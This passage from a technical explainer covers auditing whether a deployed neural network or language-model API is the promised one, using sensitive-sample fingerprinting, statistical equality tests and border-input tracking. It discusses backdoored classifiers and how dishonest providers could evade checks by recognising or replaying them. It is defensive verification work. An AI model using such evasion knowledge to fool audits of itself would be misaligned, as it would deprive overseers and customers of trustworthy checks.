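$S$ is the sum of the squared rates of change of every class's probability with respect to every parameter. If the tampering is equally likely to shift the parameters in any direction, the average squared movement in the probabilities is proportional to $S$, so the picture with the largest $S$ is a sensible choice for an owner who knows nothing about the tampering. A large $S$ doesn't guarantee a large movement, because a rise due to one parameter can cancel a fall due to another.

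The formula would pick the wrong input if applied to the raw output of the one-parameter model. The gradient of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so $S = x^2$, which is 0.81 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.26 at $x = 0.505$. VerIDeep mostly avoids this problem because it uses probabilities. Suppose the small model reported the probability of "yes" as $1/(1+e^{-10(wx-1)})$. When $w$ falls to 1.95, this probability goes from 99.97% to 99.95% at $x = 0.9$, but from 52.5% to 46.2% at $x = 0.505$. Probabilities change fastest near the boundary, so searching for a large $S$ tends to find inputs there.

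### From a photograph to a sensitive sample

The owner makes a sample by altering a natural picture through gradient ascent, which increases a chosen value in small steps.

1. The owner calculates how $S$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
2. It adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises $S$.
3. It resets any pixel value outside the valid range of 0 to 255 to the nearest valid value.
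4. It repeats these steps until the picture has drifted from the original by a fixed limit, or until it has done 1,000 rounds.

The limit is meant to keep the picture looking natural so that the provider doesn't spot it. It also caps the sensitivity, because further steps would raise $S$ but leave more visible marks. The faces that He and colleagues produced this way show mild blemishes.

The first step requires the model's parameters, since $S$ depends on gradients that only someone with the full model can calculate. An outsider who can only send pictures and read labels can't use this method.

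He and colleagues calculated $S$ only for the parameters in the model's last layer, reasoning that every known attack had to change it. They didn't design the samples to detect tampering confined to earlier layers, which could still change the model's answers.

### Why one sample isn't enough

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. The next layer multiplies that zero by a parameter, and the result is zero whether the parameter is 2.00 or 1.95. A picture that makes a neuron output zero therefore can't reveal a small change in the parameters that multiply that neuron's output.

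The owner needs a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so He and colleagues use a greedy method. They make a pool of 100 samples, pick the one that activates the most neurons, then keep adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. On a face-recognition model, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or about 80%.

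The benefit shows up when a single sample often fails. If each sample independently has a chance $p$ of changing its label, the spot-check formula gives a detection rate of $1-(1-p)^s$ for $s$ samples. Le Merrer and Trédan use it to work out how many samples a target detection rate $c$ requires:

$$s > \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

An owner needs 7 samples to detect a changed model with 99% probability if each sample has a 50% chance of changing its label, and 459 if each has a 1% chance. In one of VerIDeep's tests, a single sample detected a compressed model 50.3% of the time. Two independent samples of that quality would detect it 75% of the time, and three would detect it 88% of the time. The greedily chosen samples did better, with 84.7% for two and 95.2% for three, because each was chosen to cover changes the others might miss.

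### Detection rates, then and now

He and colleagues tried the method on four image classifiers, each of which they had tampered with in a different way. One was a face recogniser with a hidden trigger, which identified anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same man. Two were traffic-sign readers that misread stop signs, one as any other sign and the other as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The fourth was a general picture classifier whose parameters they had compressed from 32 bits to eight, which lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The table shows how often the label of at least one sample changed.

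| Change to the model | One sample | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression to eight bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, but ten samples still revealed it 99.96% of the time. These figures assume that the provider returns only the most likely label. When the provider returned the top three labels in order, a single sample revealed all four changes every time, because the order of the lower-ranked labels changes more easily than the top label does.

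Ordinary pictures were far worse than sensitive samples at detecting a changed model. Two of them detected the change in the first sign-reading model only 10.6% of the time, and one picture detected the change in the second less than 5% of the time. Testing with a photo of a stop sign would reveal the fault at once, but the owner doesn't know in advance which sign to try.

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 conference version of He, Zhang and Lee's work, compares the two approaches in more detail. The compressed model lost only 0.65 points of accuracy this time, because they had retrained it to perform well on normal pictures. An owner needed 126 ordinary pictures or eight selected sensitive samples to bring the chance of missing the compression down to 1%. By the formula above, the compression must have changed the model's label for about 3.6% of ordinary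 pictures, several times the loss of accuracy. Noticing a 0.65-point drop from the accuracy score alone, even four times out of five, would take about 16,000 pictures. Most of the gain therefore comes from comparing individual answers with a reference, and the sensitive samples reduce the number of comparisons further.

These detection rates come from drawing samples thousands of times against a few tampered models, so they may not carry over to other models or other kinds of tampering. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test on 270 modified models, made from three modern network designs using six kinds of change, including quantization and backdoors. Labels changed only 5.9 percentage points more often for VerIDeep's samples than for ordinary pictures. For two newer methods, which directly target the boundaries between classes, the differences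 were 38.7 and 42.3 points. One possible reason, suggested by the one-parameter model, is that a method that seeks the largest change in the output may still settle on an input whose label stays the same.

### When an alarm can be false

An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. If the owner recorded "cyclist" and the cloud now returns "pedestrian", something in the computation must have changed. He and colleagues therefore guarantee that their method never raises a false alarm. Le Merrer and Trédan make the same argument but explicitly assume that the original model is deterministic.

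A single mismatch is therefore enough to show, without statistics, that the model was changed. A match is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because three matching answers would still leave a 5% chance of missing compression of the kind in the table and an unknown chance of missing subtler changes.

The condition can fail in practice. Two kinds of chip may round the intermediate sums slightly differently, which rarely affects an ordinary picture but could change the answer for a sample right on the boundary. In the one-parameter model, $x = 0.5$ gives an output of exactly 1, so the smallest rounding error could change the answer, while $x = 0.505$ leaves a small margin. An owner can guard against this by testing the samples on several machines beforehand and discarding any whose answers differ, but the remaining samples will miss some very small changes. Services that pick their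 answers partly at random, as many language models do, need a different kind of comparison.

### Hiding the samples, and searching for them differently

Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, use a neural network to compress pictures into short codes, then search the codes for sensitive samples, using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next. This leaves far fewer numbers to adjust than changing a picture pixel by pixel. They aim to catch a changed model with a single sample, which would keep the owner's costs down. As in VerIDeep, the owner is checking on a cloud provider.

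*Secure and verifiable inference in deep neural networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds privacy for the user. Its system, SecureDL, generates sensitive samples in its own way and uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data that it can't read. This encryption works well for addition and multiplication but poorly for other operations, such as setting negative values to zero. SecureDL therefore replaces those operations in the network with low-degree polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. The owner has to take the reference answers from the converted network, because a good sensitive sample might detect the conversion.

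Xu and colleagues present the encryption as protecting the user's data. It should also help disguise the samples, since the server's operator can't check whether an encrypted picture looks odd. The operator could still draw conclusions from who sent the picture and when.

### When the owner is the suspect

VerIDeep helps an honest owner who doubts a cloud provider. In a black-box test, the owner is usually the one under suspicion, and the tester has never had a copy of the model. Weng and colleagues describe VerIDeep and SecureDL as complementary to their proofs, but they don't try either method, and the testers in their scheme never receive the model's parameters.

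Without a copy of the original model, the tester can't calculate the gradients needed to make a sample or work out the original's answer to it. The developer could provide the samples and answers, but then the tester would have to trust the developer. A developer who tested one model and sells another could make the samples from the one on sale, and every check would pass.

In *pvCNN*, the developer hands part of its model to an outside service provider, and could use sensitive samples to check that the provider runs this part unaltered. This check wouldn't protect a buyer, because the developer and the provider may be working together.

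A tester without a copy of the model can't rely on repeating the test pictures once the model is on sale, because the developer has already seen them and can store the old answers and return them on request. Repetition would work against a developer who didn't do this. If the developer ran a model that scored 90% for the testers and sells one that scores 80%, at least one answer in ten would differ between the two, so 29 repeated pictures would expose the swap 95% of the time. In VerIDeep, the owner works out the answers privately on its own copy, so the provider sees each sample for the first time during the check.

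Somebody outside the developer's control must therefore be able to compute the original model's answers to new inputs. They need either a copy of the model or some other trustworthy way to run it.

### Leaving a copy with a third party

In *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022), an independent organisation holds a copy of the original model. The developer sends the model to the organisation's verification server, together with an encrypted sample of data like those used in training. Anyone who buys access to the model can then get a few test pictures and their correct labels from the server, send the pictures to the provider and compare its answers with the labels. Customers need no technical knowledge of the model and no copy of it.

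The server makes the pictures as follows.

1. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from the code.
2. It takes a real picture and alters its code until the rebuilt picture gets a different label from the deposited model. The code has then just crossed a boundary between two classes.
3. It makes many new pictures from randomly chosen codes around that point, some on each side of the boundary.
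4. It discards those that look unnatural, and records the model's label for each of the rest.

The method needs only the model's labels, so the third party doesn't have to read the parameters. The developer could deposit a program that the server can run but can't easily inspect. This matters to companies that keep their parameters secret, although a program held by someone else is never entirely safe from reverse engineering.

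Wang and colleagues tested the pictures against three kinds of backdoor. Two pictures detected more than 93% of the changes to a classifier of handwritten digits and 97.9% of those to a classifier of small colour photographs. Five pictures detected every change tested. Randomly chosen pictures detected the backdoors only 10–20% of the time. Five pictures were also enough for models compressed by pruning, which means deleting the least important parameters. The pruning removed between 15% and 24% of the parameters and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

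Testing the pruned photograph classifier with two of PublicCheck's pictures detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two of VerIDeep's samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning removes the parameters that least influence the output, which are also the ones VerIDeep's samples respond to least. In the broader test, Hoque and colleagues found that the labels of PublicCheck's pictures changed 22.3 percentage points more often than those of ordinary pictures, compared with 5.9 points for VerIDeep's samples.

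The server issues each picture for one use only, so that a provider can't collect the answers and replay them. This is practical because generating a new picture at the default setting took about 2 seconds for digits or small photographs and 9 seconds for a high-resolution face.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm leaked samples would do. He and colleagues found that a tampered model became easier to catch if the attacker had retrained it on other sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues found that VerIDeep's samples lost most of their ability to detect tampering once an attacker had collected many of them, while their own samples lost very little. The two experiments used different kinds of tampering, so both results may be right. Either way, issuing each sample only once is a simple precaution.

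### What the third party has to be trusted with

PublicCheck, like VerIDeep, was designed for a dishonest cloud provider and an honest developer. A dishonest developer could get around it by depositing a different model from the one tested. The developer in the earlier example could run its 90% model for the testers, then deposit and sell the 80% model. Every customer's check would pass because the model on sale matches the deposited one, even though the published score came from the 90% model.

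The third party can close this gap by running a random selection of the testers' pictures through the deposited copy and comparing the copy's answers with those the developer reported. Since the two models disagree on at least 10% of the pictures, checking 29 of them would give a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. Spot checks also need a source of true answers that the developer doesn't control, and the deposited copy would provide one. A third party with a working copy could even run the whole test itself, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's answers.

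If a third party holds the original model, the tester must trust that party to keep the model safe, return honest labels and not show the provider the pictures in advance. A third party that the developer pays may be tempted to overlook a mismatch. Confidentiality is also a concern, because the tester's pictures would reach one more organisation.

The greatest obstacle is getting the developer's consent. A small company that sells a classifier through a marketplace may agree to deposit a copy of its model as a condition of being listed, but the leading AI companies, which don't share their models' parameters with outside testers, would probably refuse.

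### Checks that the provider recognises

Every method in this section fails if the provider can tell a check from an ordinary request. The provider can then keep the original model to answer the checks and give everyone else the cheaper one, and the owner would still see perfect matches.

This is why VerIDeep limits the changes to each photograph and PublicCheck filters out pictures that look unnatural. Wang and colleagues reported that their pictures were indistinguishable from normal ones in their tests, but Hoque and colleagues found that making checks more sensitive, including PublicCheck's, also makes them easier to recognise. An owner who can't rule out that the provider recognises the checks should still treat a mismatch as proof of a change, but should treat a match as reassuring only to the extent that the provider couldn't have known about the check.

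Ordinary pictures are the fallback. They are harder to single out, and enough of them can still reveal a substitution if somebody holds the reference answers. In the conference version of VerIDeep, each ordinary picture had a 3.6% chance of revealing the compression, so 82 pictures give a 95% chance of catching it. If a service charges a fraction of a cent per request, sending 82 pictures costs little, and far less than repeating a test with thousands of items.

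### What a match leaves open

A provider may also divert some requests to a substitute model without knowing which are checks. Suppose it diverts one request in ten, and the substitute would label half of the owner's samples differently. Each sample then has a 5% chance of exposing the substitute, so the owner needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of detecting it. In the earlier example, detecting the same diversion from a one-point drop in the average score took about 10,000 items.

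He et al. also leave out attacks on how the provider runs the model. A provider could run the right model on every picture and alter selected labels before returning them. The sensitive samples would expose this only if the provider happened to alter their labels.

Sensitive samples can show that two models are the same, or nearly so, but not that either is accurate or free of backdoors. A classifier with 55% accuracy will match its own reference answers perfectly, and so will one whose developer built in a backdoor before depositing the original, because the backdoor is then part of the original. The trojaned face recogniser in VerIDeep's experiments was detectable only because the owner had a clean version for comparison.

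Sensitive samples can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because both change the parameters. An owner who updates its own model can make new samples, but a customer would have to ask the developer whether an update caused a mismatch. If a third party held the original, the developer would have to deposit each new version with it before release. Someone would also have to test each new version, because the published score is for the old one.

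## Can a swapped language model be detected from its text alone?

One mismatch on a sensitive sample is enough to show that an image classifier has changed. But a language model can answer the same question differently every time, even if nobody has changed it, so the tester has to judge whether two sets of varying answers came from the same model.

### Why the answers vary

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

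$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 3 and 2. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

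A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability, about −0.31 for the token with a 73% chance and −1.31 for the one with a 27% chance. Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer shows how likely the model was to write it. Some APIs return these numbers with the text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide. But the numbers vary slightly with the chip and the software version, and a provider can stop returning them.

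A model's output often still varies at temperature zero, although that setting should remove the randomness. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on how busy it is. If two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

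Providers also use different software to run the same model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular serving programs with a reference program, using five open-weight models, and found that the program alone can change a model's outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all with greedy decoding. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly, so a tester who rejected a provider after one mismatch would have rejected all of them.

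### Testing a hypothesis

Cai and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the provider is honest, which means that for a prompt $x$, every answer $y$ is as likely from the provider as from the specified model:

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x).$$

The tester rejects this assumption only if the observed answers would be very unlikely under it. At a significance level of 5%, an honest provider fails one test in 20. The test's power is the chance that a dishonest provider fails.

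One way to detect a swap is to train a classifier to recognise a model's writing. In earlier research, classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues tried the method on four models and their eight-bit quantized versions, with 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. This makes sense because a quantized model mostly writes the same kinds of answers with slightly different frequencies, which are hard to infer from a single answer.

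Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. In these experiments, the models' answers were usually right about their family and developer but not about their size or quantization. A provider could also use a system prompt to make one model identify itself as another.

### Model equality testing

A tester can detect smaller differences by comparing many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

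$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ},$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each.

Suppose the prompt asks for a color in one word. The reference model outputs "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the API outputs each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two API answers match with probability $0.5$, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability $0.5$. The distance is $0.58 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the two sources had the same frequencies.

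With a limited sample, some distance will appear by chance. To find out how much, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the provider.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) that offered versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from the published model's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. That doesn't prove that Perplexity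 had swapped the model, because its answers also varied less than the original's, which a different decoding setting could explain.

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper states that nobody shared the research with the company before publication.

Cai and colleagues later found that the method's power stayed below 20% on quantized versions of smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantized version. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but when only 20% of the answers came from their eight-bit versions, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. A provider that sends one request in five to the eight-bit version could therefore expect to pass the test.

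A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* used model equality testing as a second check on three resellers, and warns that a pass does not certify that a provider is serving the right model.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times may look suspicious to a provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations.

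1. The tester gets one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model.
2. For each token in an answer, the tester looks up where it stood in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The top choice has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on.
3. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer made entirely of top choices scores zero, and unusual choices raise the score.
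4. The tester notes where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones, then repeats the process with other prompts.

If the API is running the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over 100 prompts the positions should be spread evenly. If they cluster at one end, the API's answers are systematically more or less predictable than the local model's.

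Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every rate of substitution from zero to 100%. For models quantized to four bits, the average was 39% for Gemma, 64% for Llama and 59% for Mistral, slightly to substantially better than model equality testing. For eight-bit versions of the same models, it was 5%, 13% and 5%. The test also rejects 5% of honest providers, so it was no better than chance against the eight-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The tester needs the model's parameters to calculate the ranks, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

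### Honest providers that fail

The provider's distribution can differ from the specified one even if its parameters are correct. Zhu and colleagues found that one service running Mistral-7B always left out the space at the start of an answer. Model equality testing rejected this service every time, because the missing space shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

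Hidden system prompts are a more common problem. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked the input token counts of 75 endpoints for known messages. For 44% of the endpoints, the count did not fit the model's official message format, and some of these providers had added their own system prompts. The researchers then tested five small models with three different system prompts, without changing any parameters. Model equality testing wrongly rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, and the rank-based test rejected 8. Three of the five models failed model equality testing even when the system prompt was a single space.

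AgentProv compares a model's choice of tools instead of its wording. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records how often it picks each one. This method wrongly rejected only one of the 15 combinations. In a separate experiment with 1,000 requests per endpoint, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

Tool choices are less useful for detecting partial substitution. AgentProv failed to detect GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o when half of the requests still went to the real model. It also failed to detect GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4 when 40% of requests still went to the real model. Wang and colleagues point out that such a provider has to pay for the real model much of the time, but it would still save money on the other requests.

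### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a different temperature or system prompt affects all of a provider's answers, whereas partial substitution affects only some. Its method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look wrong.

The tester runs the claimed model locally to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token, $s_t$, is its log probability with the sign reversed. At temperature $T$, the model itself implies an average surprisal $H_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ at each position. The score of a whole answer is

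$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 60, and the model's own answers would average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, then $z = 4$.

The tester doesn't know what temperature the provider used, so the method tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and uses the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This fitted temperature also accounts for much of the effect of other settings. The method then counts the answers that score above 3.

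To decide how many atypical answers to allow, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that vary in temperature, system prompt, repetition penalty and precision. The threshold is high enough that an honest provider using any one of these configurations would fail at most about 5% of the time. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so an endpoint failed if it gave 8 or more atypical answers.

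Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest and ordinary, based on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. Outsiders can't be certain that all 26 were honest, but a dishonest one would more likely have raised this figure than lowered it.

The researchers then mixed in answers from other models. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. The rate was zero for long answers that the researchers had collected from the developer's own platform at its default settings, and it was only 7% even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted. When another company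 served the same older model, the method detected 10% substitution 69% of the time, so a substitute's settings can matter as much as its parameters.

Mei and colleagues also adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. Neither test detected 10% substitution in any of the main short-answer comparisons. Much of the older tests' apparent sensitivity may therefore depend on knowing exactly how an honest provider would run the model.

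API-TAIL can also miss quantization, because its list of legitimate configurations includes some quantized versions. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. Testers therefore still have to read a provider's documentation before accusing it.

### Estimating how many requests go elsewhere

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) try to measure the share of requests that a provider diverts to another model. Their method, IRIS, prompts the model for short random strings, such as eight digits. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model.

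The cost depends on whether the substitute gives answers that the real model almost never would. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of requests goes to the substitute, and a share $q$ of its answers are telltale ones of this kind. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below $\delta$, the tester needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

requests. With 10% of requests diverted, telltale answers 80% of the time and a 5% chance of a miss, this gives 38 requests. Halving the diverted share doubles the number. If the two models give similar answers with only slightly different frequencies, halving the share quadruples it.

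In mixtures of answers from 17 commercial and open models, the researchers typically needed about 8 requests to distinguish a provider diverting 40% of requests from an honest one, and 64 for a provider diverting 5%. With a fixed budget of 80 requests, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms 1.7% of the time. These two rates exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because their answers were too hard to tell apart.

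Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. A tester who used one of those providers as the reference for another would nearly always have found a difference.

### Finding the closest known model

Parikh's method applies a more lenient test, checking whether any other known model fits the answers better than the claimed one. It uses everyday questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a poet", and compares the answers with profiles of 94 models. With forty answers, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

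In October 2026 Parikh used all 96 questions to check 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. For 92 endpoints, the best match was the claimed model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched how Gemma 4 divides text into tokens. Another mismatch was consistent with the claimed model running without its usual reasoning step, and two remained unexplained. Swaps therefore seem much rarer on OpenRouter than among the unofficial resellers described earlier. But this test would usually miss quantization, because a quantized model usually still resembles its original more than any other model.

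Parikh also used billing records to look for hidden instructions. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. The extra text was there on every request, but the bill doesn't show what it was or whether xAI or OpenRouter added it.

For closed models, a tester can check resellers against the developer's official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by asking models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Once the tester has stored the official API's answers, an audit takes 250 requests and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. A changed system prompt can also make a reseller fail the audit. More importantly, the method assumes that the official API serves the model it claims to, so it can't detect a swap by the developer.

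### Inputs on the border between two tokens

If testers suspect the developer of a closed model, they have no trusted copy to compare the API with, but they can still compare its current answers with its past ones. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) to do this cheaply. Like VerIDeep, it uses inputs close to the boundary between two answers, but it finds them by trial and error, without access to the model's parameters.

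1. The tester sends a large number of random one-token inputs to the API, three times each, at the lowest available temperature.
2. Most inputs give the same first token all three times. The tester keeps those that give at least two different ones, which are called border inputs.
3. The tester sends each border input another 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. Later, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the record.

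If two tokens are exactly tied, three attempts will show both of them 75% of the time. Limited precision makes exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The small variations between runs that ruin exact comparison also help to reveal near-ties.

Low temperature makes these inputs very sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a difference that would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough.

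Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, their measure of how much evidence a request provides reduces to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens and $\delta$ is the change in the gap between their scores. If the tokens are tied, $p$ stays at one half, and the evidence grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, the other's probability shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the evidence disappears. The theorem extends this to any number of tokens and to almost every possible direction of change in the parameters.

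Requesting the same input three times can still mislead, because when two tokens are tied, all three answers match 25% of the time. This would happen on all five inputs in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine open-weight models that they had altered by further training, deleting parameters or adding random noise. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model is rated more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 50% is guessing. With hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, B3IT reached 90% for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 61% at that price and needed $67, about 30 times as much, to reach 88%. B3IT scored 87% on models that had received a single extra step of training. The comparison did not test quantization.

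Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token the model produced.

In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public records confirmed one of these, showing that on January 29 the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. A customer who hadn't read the announcement could have discovered the change from the answers.

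### How the methods compare

| Method | What the tester needs besides the API | What the tester learns | Cost of a check | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A copy of the model, or earlier answers from the API | Whether two sets of answers differ | Less than a dollar | Hidden system prompts cause false alarms |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A copy of the model | Whether the answers are typical of that model | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Misses most eight-bit quantization |
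| AgentProv | A copy of the model or a trusted API | Whether the model chooses tools differently | 1,000 requests, less than a dollar | Missed swaps affecting half of requests |
| API-TAIL | A copy of the model | Whether some answers came from another model | Less than 16 cents, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics chip | No power against an older release in one setting |
| IRIS | Answers from trusted APIs | What share of requests goes to a substitute | 80 requests in the main trial | Closely related models |
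| One-word answers | Profiles of known models | Which known model is closest | About 7 cents | Says little about quantization |
| B3IT | Earlier answers from the same API | Whether anything has changed | 2.20 dollars a year, if hourly | No border inputs on about a fifth of endpoints |

### Taking a baseline during the evaluation

Because B3IT does not require a copy of the model, an outside tester can find border inputs while evaluating a closed model, record its answers, and check whether it still gives the same answers after it goes on sale.

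This check works best against a developer who doesn't expect it and who changes models carelessly or to save money. Random one-token inputs look nothing like normal requests, so a determined developer could recognise them and replay the baseline answers in the same proportions. New border inputs wouldn't prevent this, because the tester has to send each one to the developer to record its baseline. Using ordinary customer accounts would at least make it harder for the developer to connect the later checks with the evaluation.

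The developer could also cheat when the tester records the baseline by answering the test questions with the better model and the border inputs with the cheaper one. All later checks would then match the baseline. The tester can guard against this by recording repeated answers to some of the real test questions and comparing them with later answers using model equality testing. This costs more and detects fewer small changes, but the developer can't send those questions to the cheaper model without lowering its score.

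Even an innocent software update could disturb a near-tie, so the tester should treat an alarm as a reason to ask the developer for an explanation and repeat part of the original test.

A baseline cannot show that the tested model was the one the developer had promised. If the developer substituted another model before the tester's first request and kept it running, every comparison with the baseline would match. Text from the API can show that the model has stayed the same, but identifying the model requires a trusted reference or evidence from the machine that runs it.

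## Can cryptographic proof or sealed hardware close the gaps?

A developer can give a tester evidence about a hidden model without handing over a copy. The developer can attach a mathematical proof to each answer, or run the model on a chip that signs a statement about the program and parameters it has loaded. Either can link an answer to a particular model, which the text of the answer can't do.

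### Checking a calculation at random points

In 2017 Ghodsi and colleagues built what they believed was the first system for proving that a cloud company had run a neural network correctly. *SafetyNets* relies on the sum-check protocol, which lets a client check a claimed total without adding up all the terms. Suppose the terms are the values of

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_1x_2$$

at the four points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the company claims that they add up to 11.

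1. The company adds up over $x_2$ only and sends the resulting formula, $5x_1 + 3$.
2. The client checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, which they do ($3 + 8$). It then picks a random number for $x_1$, say 4, at which the formula gives 23.
3. The company now has to show that $g(4, x_2)$ adds up to 23. It sends the formula $7x_2 + 8$, and the client checks that $8 + 15 = 23$.
4. The client picks a random number for $x_2$, say 5, at which this formula gives 43. It puts 4 and 5 into the original $g$, also gets 43, and accepts the claim.

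A company that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at the client's random number. The company would then have another false claim to defend, and the client would detect it with its own calculation at the end. With two variables this saves no work, but a sum over 30 variables has about a billion terms, and checking it takes only 30 rounds.

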